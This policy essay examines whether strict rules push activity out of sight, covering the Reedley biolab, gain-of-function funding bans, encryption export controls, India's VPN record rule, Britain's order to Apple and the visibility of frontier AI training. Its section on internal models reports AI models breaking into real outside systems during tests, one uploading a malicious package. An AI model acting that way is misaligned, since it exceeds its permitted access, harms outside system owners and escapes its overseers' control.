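In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a farming town in California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that had supposedly been empty for years. Inside she found people in lab coats, about 1,000 mice, and freezers containing thousands of vials. Officials returned with a warrant in March 2023. The company running the site had no laboratory licence and had not registered with the state as a producer of medical waste, according to *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

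Jia Bei Zhu, the Chinese citizen who controlled the company, was using a false name. A Canadian court had issued a warrant for his arrest in a case over stolen American technology, and his California business sold fraudulent Covid tests.

CDC staff inspected the warehouse in May 2023. From the labels, they listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents and reported no evidence of select agents. But they tested nothing, and many of the vials had coded labels or none. Local officials later reported finding a freezer labeled "Ebola", the name of a select agent. Nobody could produce a photograph of the label, and the officials had already destroyed the contents by the time the CDC answered their email about it.

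Federal agencies and the committee also disagree about what the laboratory was for. The FDA, CDC and FBI concluded that the pathogens were left over from a failed attempt to make Covid tests and posed no risk to humans, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*. The committee thought the test business did not explain most of the labelled pathogens, and called the CDC's refusal to test them baffling. The CDC told Newsweek that the committee's report contained many inaccuracies, and that it had no authority to investigate or seize samples there on its own.

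The committee's description of the gaps in the law is easier to check. Buyers of certain cold medicines in the United States must show identification, because criminals can turn the medicines into methamphetamine. No such rule covered pathogens outside the select agent list, and Zhu's company had bought some from reputable American laboratories. The federal government also did not oversee privately funded research unless it involved select agents. Years earlier, Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, had told Aftergood that American pathogen research outside the select agent rules was a "Wild West".

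If the labels were accurate, the Reedley laboratory never had to be on the select agent register, so regulation did not drive it off. It did hide from other authorities, including the city and the state, but Zhu had reasons to hide that had nothing to do with biosecurity law. Prosecutors say he moved the company from nearby Fresno and renamed it to escape a customer's lawsuit, while the committee says it left after a fire and a threat of eviction. If the freezer did contain Ebola, he was also breaking the select agent rules, but he was a fugitive selling fake tests and would have avoided officials anyway.

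For the same reason, he would probably have ignored a wider register of laboratories. A rule requiring suppliers to check their customers would have been harder for him to avoid, since he needed the suppliers to send him the samples. American regulators took the same approach with gun kits.

In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu of fraud, distributing misbranded medical devices and lying to the FDA. Reedley's city manager told ABC30 that none of the charges concerned the biological material (*Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed*, 2026). The court postponed his sentencing again in October (KMJ, *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley*, 2026). After the verdict, Congressman David Valadao urged Congress to pass a bill on illegal laboratories, saying lawmakers still had to close the gaps in federal oversight (Capitol Releases).

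Authorities have since linked the Reedley laboratory to another in a Las Vegas home. The committee acknowledged that nobody knows how many more there are. Two connected sites, one of them discovered because of a hose, don't provide a basis for estimating what share of laboratories is hidden.

### Cutting off the money

Governments fund much pathogen research, so they can restrict it by withdrawing that funding. This differs from registration and licensing because a scientist with other funding is still allowed to continue.

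In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. These experiments are a form of gain-of-function research, a broad term for work that gives an organism a new or stronger property. The White House also asked scientists with other funding to stop such work voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later exempted ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such proposals.

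The NIH grant that supported bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, through the American nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, began in mid-2014. That was several months before the pause, which some critics claim pushed this research to the institute. The grant continued during the pause, and scientists still dispute whether some of the work counted as gain-of-function and should have stopped. That dispute is about how well the NIH enforced its own rule and doesn't show that a project left the United States.

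Moving abroad would not have restored a paused grant either, since the pause applied to American funding wherever scientists spent it. Good evidence of relocation would be a project that lost its American funding and then resumed in another country with non-American funding, preferably under the same scientists. The Wuhan grant does not fit that description.

President Trump imposed broader restrictions by executive order in May 2025. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern", and suspended it elsewhere until the government had written a new policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the instructions the agency issued that May and June. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, forty projects that agencies suspended in 2025 remain on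 hold, about half of them on tuberculosis.

The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released in July 2026, bans federal funding for seven kinds of gain-of-function work that could seriously harm society. Before applying for a grant, a scientist must state in writing whether her project falls, or might fall, into the banned category. An independent body reviews borderline projects. The government wants these projects redesigned, so it requires the scientist to plan changes that keep her experiments out of the banned category.

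The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say the rules don't apply to them. A scientist who makes a false statement can lose her current funding and her eligibility for more for up to five years. If the body audits as many statements as it is allowed to, she has a strong reason to be honest compared with the laser hobbyist, who has a 1 percent chance of being caught.

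Privately funded work mostly remains outside the policy. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must report any privately funded work of this kind once a year, which amounts to a small register. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, although ignoring this advice may count against them if they later apply for a grant. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in the government's new rules on screening DNA orders.

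A scientist who wanted to continue a banned project might therefore find it easier to join a private American company than to emigrate. A company with no federal funding would not have to report the project under this policy, though it would still have to register any select agents. The scientist could not take a federal grant abroad, because the policy also bans funding for the same research in other countries.

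Many scientists worry more that researchers will stop their work than that they will continue it unlisted. The American Society for Microbiology said that the policy's broad definitions would impede the country's ability to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Huxiu reports that Gronvall expects a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict because its wording is so unclear.

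The 40 suspended projects are documented, but the wider chilling effect is still a prediction. Scientists who lost funding in 2025 may keep publishing earlier results for years, so the literature will be slow to show what they did next. Papers list their authors' institutions, so repeating Dias's study around 2030 could show whether the scientists on those projects had moved to another country, joined a company, changed subject or stopped publishing.

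## Building it in another country: encryption

Encryption software is a good test of whether strict rules in one country push a technology's development into another, because a programmer can emigrate with everything she needs on a laptop, unlike a microbiologist, who has to leave her freezers behind. For most of the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to export encryption software.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right secret number, called a key, can read it. A key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys. Denning (1997), in *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*, reports that a French student found one in eight days by trying keys on 120 workstations and a few supercomputers. In early 1997 a Berkeley student with 250 computers found one in three and a half hours.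 A 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work as a 40-bit key, and trying every 128-bit key is impossible in practice.

### What needed a licence

The State Department kept encryption on its Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles. *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, by the trade lawyers Altman and McGlone, describes the rules as they stood in 1996. Exporting almost any software that could keep information secret required the department's approval, with exceptions for products such as cash machines and pay television. An engineer who flew abroad with such software on a floppy disk had exported it, possibly illegally.

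The department relied almost entirely on the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications, to decide what needed a licence and who should get one. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, so export controls were the NSA's only effective way to limit what foreigners used. But the controls did not cover products that foreigners developed themselves. An American company could not escape the controls by showing that its foreign customers could already buy something as good.

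Officials readily approved mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. A company selling abroad could apply for permission to export stronger encryption, or avoid the delay by shipping a weak version. Netscape, for example, offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and foreigners one with 40-bit keys.

In December 1996 the government began letting companies export encryption of any strength if they built in "key recovery", which meant that someone kept a spare key the authorities could obtain. Companies working towards this could export 56-bit products in the meantime. But key recovery made American products harder to sell. In 1998 a committee advising the government complained that foreign governments and security firms were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door.

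The government loosened the rules that year and largely dropped them in January 2000. Companies could then export mass-market encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review. People who published their source code for free needed no review. They only had to send the government one email with a copy of the code or its web address, a requirement close to registration in the strict sense.

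### Counting foreign products

Opponents of the controls argued that foreigners were building their own encryption. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. They updated an older survey by posting requests on mailing lists and searching trade magazines and the web. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

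Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar tried to repeat the count 17 years later in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016). They gathered about 600 products by appealing to readers of Schneier's security blog and newsletter, and found more on Wikipedia, in app stores and on the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted 865 products in total, 546 of them from outside the United States. Both teams regarded their counts as incomplete.

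| Date of count | American products | Foreign products | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | 823 | 570 | 41% |
| December 1997 | 963 | 656 | 41% |
| May 1999 | not recounted | 805 | unknown |
| February 2016 | 304 | 546 | 64% |

(The first row comes from the older survey as Denning reports it. The share for 2016 leaves out 15 products whose country the researchers could not identify.)

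The rise from 570 to 805 shows that foreigners could build encryption while American companies were under export controls, but not that the controls were the reason they did, since the internet was creating demand for encryption everywhere. During 1997, the only year for which the older survey gives both figures, the number of American products grew by 17 percent and the number of foreign ones by 15 percent. If the controls had been driving development abroad, the foreign share should have risen that year, but it did not.

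The later figures support the same conclusion. The foreign share was higher in 2016, 16 years after the controls were largely lifted, than it was while they were in force. Very few of the products from 1999 were still on the list, which makes it less plausible that the controls had given foreign companies a lasting head start. The comparison is rough, because the market had changed and a blog's readers may know of different products than subscribers to a 1990s mailing list did.

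The number of products is also a poor measure of how good they were or how many people used them. Hoffman and colleagues could identify only 167 of the 805 foreign products, about a fifth, as using one of the stronger methods they listed. Some of the increase may have come from better searching. Mexico's total went from one to six because the researchers found a company that had existed since 1996.

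### What the manufacturers said

The 1999 report gives more direct evidence by quoting foreign companies' websites. JCP, a British company, called American export versions "crippled". Cybernetica, in Estonia, told customers that it didn't care about export restrictions because there were none. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a product that gave 128-bit protection to people whose American software was limited to 40 bits. The product would have had little purpose if American companies had been free to export the full version.

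Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, probably gained the most. According to the government's advisory committee, it broke into internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within four years it had 250 employees and half the European market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so American companies were losing sales of other software too.

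These statements link particular products to the American rules, which a count cannot do. But they are advertisements meant to win customers, and a company that would have existed without the rules still had good reason to mention that its rivals were bound by them. The report quotes eight of the 512 foreign manufacturers and distributors. One company it profiles, the British firm Sophos, moved into data security in 1985, before browsers existed.

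The actions of American companies are better evidence of relocation. PGP, RSA and Sun bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad, which let them ship products from countries with looser controls. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American group that opposed the controls, also describes American companies moving their encryption divisions to countries such as Switzerland. Neither source gives the number of jobs or products that moved.

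Much of the foreign industry would surely have grown without the controls. When the American government asked for designs for a new encryption standard in 1997, 10 of the 15 candidates came from abroad, and two Belgians designed the winner. Hoffman and colleagues wrote that foreign development was not a case of technology slipping away from the United States, because the expertise was already available in many places. The controls probably moved some American work abroad and some sales to foreign companies, without creating the foreign industry.

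### Weakening the product to fit the rule

Most American companies changed their products instead of hiding their encryption or moving it abroad. By the test applied earlier to redesigned chips, this counts as displacement only if the new version still does what worried the authorities. A 40-bit browser was weaker, so the rule worked on every foreigner who used it unmodified. Those who installed SafePassage, a foreign-made add-on that Denning describes, got 128-bit protection back, and the rule no longer limited them.

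People who thought they were under surveillance had the most reason to look for such an add-on. The controls were therefore better at keeping ordinary communications readable than at exposing careful spies or criminals.

The weak versions also caused unintended harm. A browser and a website have to agree on an encryption method before they can exchange anything secret, and they normally use the strongest one they share. American websites therefore had to support the export-grade methods to serve foreign visitors. Many still supported them long after 2000, because removing old code takes effort and might lock out people with old browsers.

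In 2015 researchers announced two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an eavesdropper trick modern software into using export-grade encryption. The researchers who found Logjam estimated that about 8 percent of the million most popular websites were initially vulnerable to it. Some American government websites were vulnerable to FREAK. Software makers had to remove code that had served no purpose for 15 years. The flaws put Americans at risk too, although the export rules were never meant to weaken their encryption.

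### Rules on using encryption at home

Some governments restricted the encryption their own residents could use. The Electronic Privacy Information Center listed ten in 1999, including Russia and China, and noted that many did not seem to enforce their rules.

France had long required official approval for strong encryption. A 1996 law let people use it more freely if they left their keys with an approved third party. A French bank that obeyed these rules had weaker protection than its foreign competitors, while a criminal could download a strong encryption program in minutes. In January 1999 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that France would drop the third-party key system and give the authorities better technical equipment instead.

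In Russia, a presidential decree of 1995 banned developing, selling or using encryption without a licence from a state security agency. Later laws concentrated on companies that run messaging services, which are easier to find than their users. Telegram, a messaging company run from abroad by its Russian founder, agreed in 2017 to have its company details entered in a state register. But it refused to hand over the keys to users' messages, and Russia ordered internet providers to block it in April 2018. Millions of Russians kept using it, and the government lifted the block in 2020. Telegram was willing to register its name and address, but it rejected the duties that came with being on the list, as Binance did with the American register of money transmitters.

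In October 1999, China issued rules that required approval to make or sell encryption products and gave companies until the end of January 2000 to register the foreign encryption they used. Almost every computer and mobile phone contained some encryption, so the registration duty appeared to cover nearly every business. After foreign companies and governments protested, officials explained that the rules covered only products whose main purpose was encryption. China has since exempted most consumer products from approval, but it still blocks many foreign services and requires licenses for VPNs. Apple removed unlicensed VPN apps from its Chinese store in 2017.

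France gave up a rule that depended on millions of users obeying it. China has had more success by controlling the companies that connect users to the internet, although people there still get round its blocks.

### India's rule on customer records

VPN companies route customers' encrypted traffic through their own servers, and many promise to keep no record of what customers do. On April 28, 2022, India's computer security agency, CERT-In, ordered VPN companies, data centres and cloud providers to register their customers' verified names and keep the information for at least five years after a customer leaves (CERT-In, 2022). Other required items include customers' addresses, contact numbers, the internet addresses assigned to them and their reason for using the service (Internet Society, 2022).

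According to The Quint, a company that ignored the order risked a fine of up to 100,000 rupees (about $1,300 at the time), and the people responsible risked up to a year in prison. The agency later extended the deadline to September 25, 2022 for smaller firms and for verifying customers.

ExpressVPN (2022) announced on June 2 that it was removing its servers from India. Customers could still get an Indian internet address, but it would come from servers in Singapore and the UK. The company said customers would notice "minimal difference". NordVPN's *India orders VPN companies to collect and store user data* (2022) gave June 26 as the shutdown date for NordVPN's Indian servers, and Surfshark left as well.

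The link between the rule and the move is unusually clear here. The companies left within weeks and named the rule as the reason, and ExpressVPN promised to return if India let VPNs operate without keeping records, according to The Record's *ExpressVPN pulls servers out of India over cybersecurity law* (2022). Companies have a commercial motive to advertise their commitment to privacy, but these companies also removed their servers.

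Moving was easy because a VPN company can rent servers in another country within days. Keeping records would have broken the promise that attracted these companies' customers. In the notation used earlier, m was small and r was large. The penalty hardly mattered to companies with no staff in India to arrest.

India may not have lost much information, though. Some of the companies ran servers that kept data only in temporary memory, which is erased when the machine is switched off (MakeUseOf, 2022). The Indian police could have seized such a server and found nothing on it. So the rule pushed the servers out of the country, but the customers' identities were already hidden from the authorities before then.

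Moving the servers also left the companies' legal position unsettled, because the agency said its order covered anyone who served users in India, wherever the company was based. India, like China, could pressure app stores, and in early 2025 Apple and Google removed several VPN apps from their Indian stores after a government order.

### Apple's protected backups in Britain

Apple usually holds the keys to its customers' iCloud backups, so it can hand over the contents when it receives a warrant. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection keep the keys on their own devices, and Apple can't read most of what they store. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to make sure it could still read this data. The order, a "technical capability notice", originally covered Americans' backups as well as Britons', according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government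 order demanding access to Apple data*.

In February 2025, Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users rather than build a way into it for every customer in the world. Apple says the protection is no longer available to new users in Britain for ten kinds of data, including device backups, photos and notes, while iMessage and FaceTime remain fully encrypted. Britons who already use the feature will have to turn it off themselves to keep their accounts, because Apple can't do it for them. Users elsewhere can still turn it on.

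Britain dropped the first notice after months of American pressure but issued a second that covered only British customers. On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), which hears certain national security cases, publicly confirmed that Apple had received a notice, which the government had refused to admit for almost two years. The tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful and expects a full hearing in the first half of 2027. As of November 21, new British users still could not turn on the feature, and Apple had set no deadline for existing users to turn it off, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

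The government says the notice only requires Apple to keep giving the police help it has given for years. Martin (2026) writes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple appears to have complied by withdrawing the feature. If so, the order worked on Apple, which stayed in Britain and kept its customers' data readable. Its effect on the people the police want to catch depends on how they responded.

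Schneier and colleagues predicted that smart criminals would easily switch to foreign products if governments weakened the popular ones. Officials at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services when they learned of government access. Advanced Data Protection was optional, so its users had already gone to some trouble to protect their backups. They are probably more willing than most iPhone owners to look for a substitute, which suggests that the order will miss more of its targets than one would expect from the number of affected accounts. But plenty of criminals are careless, and the police catch many of them through their carelessness.

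### Why encryption was so easy to move

Cryptographers publish the best encryption methods so that others can search them for weaknesses. A good method stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. The American controls exempted information in the public domain, so a foreign programmer could legally learn a method from an American textbook and write her own version.

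A finished program is also free to copy. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the email encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case without charges. Source code printed on paper was legal to export, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe rebuilt a new version of PGP by scanning books that contained its code.

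Copying can also keep a program available after its developers stop working on it. The anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program, abandoned it in 2014. Schneier and colleagues found at least three successors, based in France, Germany and Tanzania, and 182 GitHub projects that contained copies of the code.

Finally, encryption needs hardly any equipment. One person can write an encryption program on an ordinary computer, and users can run it on computers they already own. A government that wants to stop this has no rare material to track and no specialised hardware comparable to the advanced AI chips that the United States now licenses.

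These advantages are weaker for a service than for a program. Apple, Telegram and the VPN companies depend on servers, and most of their customers reach them through an app store. Britain could therefore remove a feature for millions of iPhone owners by ordering one company to do so. It could not do the same with VeraCrypt, the French successor to TrueCrypt, because anyone who already has a copy can keep using it and share it.

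## How visible frontier AI development is from outside

Koonin thinks AI development leaves nothing for an outside monitor to detect. As he describes it, AI resembles encryption, which spread easily because one person with an ordinary computer could write and run it. He says researchers publish their methods, the chips are on sale, and a data centre that trains language models differs from one that handles advertising "only in degree, not in kind". For a determined developer, he writes, "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". The finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy in seconds. He therefore warns that a lab could respond to supervision by leaving, spreading out its work or publishing its model.

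In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing rule, so governments would have to watch data centres for large training runs. As training got cheaper, more people could afford it, and the surveillance would have to grow. Their example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, which took 60 days to train on 384 chips. At the rental prices they quoted, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, but they estimated less than $1 million because bulk buyers pay less. They accepted that licensing only the most powerful models might be more practical, but thought it would "at most, buy a few years of time".

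Falcon was far smaller than the models that registration laws are meant to cover. It had 40 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb takes about 2.4 × 10^23 operations, or roughly a four-hundredth of New York's threshold. Nobody could track everyone who rents 384 chips, but a register of frontier developers only has to cover the few companies that use hundreds of times as much computing as Falcon did, and at that scale Koonin's difference of degree is large enough to see.

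### What a frontier lab needs

To finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, a company would need about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022. This assumes that each chip, which can do about 10^15 operations a second, achieves perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. With cooling, the chips would draw around 45 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million. With newer chips, the company would need fewer of them, but it would still need an industrial building with a large power supply.

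Outsiders can find large AI data centres. The research group Epoch AI tracks the largest ones using satellite images and building permits. In 2025 an environmental law group flew over the Memphis data centre of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with a thermal camera and found 33 gas turbines running. The company had applied for a permit covering 15.

It is much harder to see what the chips are doing. The campus OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, was planned for about 1,200 megawatts, so a 45-megawatt training run would take up less than 4 percent of it. Koonin is right that a satellite can't tell whether that part is training a new model or answering customers' questions. But an authority can tell from the buildings which companies could be training a frontier model, and that is most of what it needs to find a company missing from a register of names.

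Few companies develop frontier models. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving these models the way aviation regulators approve aircraft, put the cost of training the most capable ones at over $100 million each. Toner and Fist, summarising a series of expert workshops in 2023, noted that a few companies ran the large, tightly connected chip clusters that developers used to train these models. Governments could therefore ask those companies to check who their biggest customers were. Toner and Fist warned that heavier rules might push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, which officials would find much harder to track.

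The industry has since grown much larger. *Fortune* reported that Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. This growth makes the industry as a whole easier to notice, but a training run of any given size is now a smaller share of it.

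### What ties a lab to a country

Data centres take years to build and connect to the grid, and nobody can move one quickly. But a lab can rent computers in another country and operate them from its existing offices, so a data centre's location limits where a training run can happen more than where the company can be based.

The chips are a stronger tie to the United States. Frontier labs outside China depend almost entirely on chips designed by American companies and mostly made by one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. American export law can apply even when these chips are shipped from one foreign country to another. A lab that left California to escape American supervision might therefore need American permission to equip its new data centre.

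Staff and investors also make moving harder. Experienced researchers are scarce, many live around San Francisco or London, and some would join a competitor rather than emigrate. Anthropic sold shares to the public on Nasdaq in 2026, so American securities law requires it to publish accounts and disclose risks even if it moves its offices.

Having customers in a place doesn't stop a lab from leaving, but it makes leaving less useful. New York's law would still apply to a lab that left the state but kept its customers there, just as American law applied to Binance.

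The cost of relocation, m in the earlier notation, is therefore very high for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, so registering would have to be a heavy burden before moving became the better choice. For a smaller firm that rents everything, m can be low. Manus, a start-up from China that builds AI agents on other companies' models, had no huge training cluster to leave behind when it moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025.

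Koonin also suggests that a lab could publish its model. This would not hide the lab, because everyone would know who had made the model and could test it. Outsiders would not see how the model was used later, because people can copy and modify it on their own computers. The lab would also be giving away a product that its investors had paid for.

### How much computing will the next lab need?

The figure of 32,000 chips assumes today's training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. To put models on one scale, they took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. They fitted a formula in which a score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. They then related capability, C, to training compute, F:

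C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in the same family share a training recipe but differ in the compute used, and found an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep C the same after a year of that growth, log F has to fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, which means dividing the compute by e^1.77, or roughly six.

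If the computation needed for a given result falls 36-fold in two years, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would then take about 2.8 × 10^24. The training run would need about 900 H100s and cost about $4 million.

The estimate of sixfold is very uncertain. Depending on the model family, the range runs from no improvement at all to fiftyfold a year.

| Yearly reduction in compute | Basis | Operations needed in two years | H100s for a 90-day run |
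|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bottom of the range | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 4-fold | Llama 2 models | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2,000 |
| 6-fold | Central estimate | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |
| 20-fold | Llama 3.1 models | 2.5 × 10^23 | 80 |

Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 figure least. But even at the fourfold rate, a conspicuous industrial project would shrink enough to fit in an ordinary commercial data centre.

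A small hidden project might not get the full benefit of improved methods. Ho and colleagues assumed that methods improve at the same rate at every scale because they lacked the data to test this. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. The project would also need to know the new methods. Koonin says this knowledge is public, but leading labs now keep many of their best techniques secret.

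In two years, 900 chips might be enough to train a model as good as today's best, though the leading labs would probably have something much better by then. A register of frontier developers could still list the right companies, but it would miss a small project with 900 chips. That matters if today's best models are already dangerous enough to need watching.

### Anthropic's figures

Some frontier models already need less computing than outsiders assumed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives data on the training of Anthropic's models, a kind of information labs rarely share. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records.

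In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure covers all stages of training and discusses what it means for international agreements that rely on monitoring computers. One commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than people had thought. Another pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more, and that the danger depends on how much compute the most harmful abilities require.

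In early 2025, Anthropic told the researcher Ethan Mollick, in a note that Willison reproduces, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind its models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). They misjudged its training runs even though they could see its data centres, funding and products. He also said a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone would miss some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, although he expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

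A model can also improve without a larger pretraining run, the most conspicuous stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, it attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability.

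Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such a shift would weaken rules based on scale. He argued that governments could tell which companies were building larger models by tracking scarce chips and energy, but would find this harder if progress came from elsewhere. He also thought pretraining might be reaching its limits, but that hasn't happened so far at OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the company's pretraining results have improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Caputo's concern about the rules is still reasonable, since the Claude figures show that a model can advance the frontier without crossing a 10^26 threshold.

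### Models that stay inside the company

A lab can keep its best model out of sight without evading anyone, simply by not releasing it. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees doubt that the companies can release these models safely, and some at both companies have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use.

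Kaplan's charts include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Anthropic's best public model. The August model had existed for at least three months without being released, and the public learned how it performed only because Anthropic chose to publish the chart. Outsiders who study public models are therefore studying an older generation. This delay isn't displacement, because no rule caused it. Companies have always tested models before selling them, and a longer delay may be the responsible choice.

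A company can also use a model internally without releasing it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. People could see the proof but could not test the model. *Certified Safe* had identified unapproved internal use as an enforcement problem for licensing in 2024. A company without permission to sell a model could still use it for its own research, where no customer would notice.

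Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Several incidents in 2026 support this. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the test setup had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, according to the company's September 2026 assessment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests.

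Unreleased OpenAI models also broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI learned from Hugging Face's announcement that the intruders were its own models. McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left this incident outside the rules. A lower threshold could make such a model subject to reporting, but OpenAI could not have reported the intrusion before it knew its models were responsible.

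Outsiders learned of the break-ins because the models reached somebody else's computers. If a model misbehaves only within its developer's network, there is no outside victim to report it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that "the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs". The company proposes publishing how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates its computing power.

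### What happened when chips needed a licence

No country has had compulsory registration of frontier developers for long enough to show whether it drives them away. American controls on AI chips are the nearest test. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most powerful AI chips to China, and for the first few years officials normally refused to grant one. This rule is much harsher than a duty to register, so it should drive more development away.

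Export controls on AI chips have certainly caused some smuggling. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty to smuggling and illegal exports. Prosecutors said that he and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or a sixth of the number in the training run described above. On December 8, 2025, the day the Justice Department announced the case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China.

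Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled into China. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate would be enough for four such training runs at once, while the lowest would not be enough for one. The range is too wide to tell whether smuggling was a minor or major source of China's computing power.

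Much can remain uncertain about even a large and visible chip buyer. The *New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that separated from a Chinese gaming business in 2023, had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the export rules, and the Singapore police were also investigating it. Nvidia said it had found no reason to believe chips had been diverted. The purchases, the company's Chinese connections and the investigations are established, but those reports did not establish that Megaspeed sent chips to China.

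Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres to get access to Nvidia's chips. This relocation was generally legal so long as a foreign company owned and ran the data centre. The companies moved the computing but kept their headquarters and most of their engineers in China.

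Neither response hid the Chinese developers themselves. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish many of their models and describe how they trained them. But outsiders struggle to find out where some of the hardware came from and where it is. A rule that only required these companies to identify themselves would have given them little reason to move computers or deal with smugglers.

Developers can also make up for limited computing power through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard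 technique.

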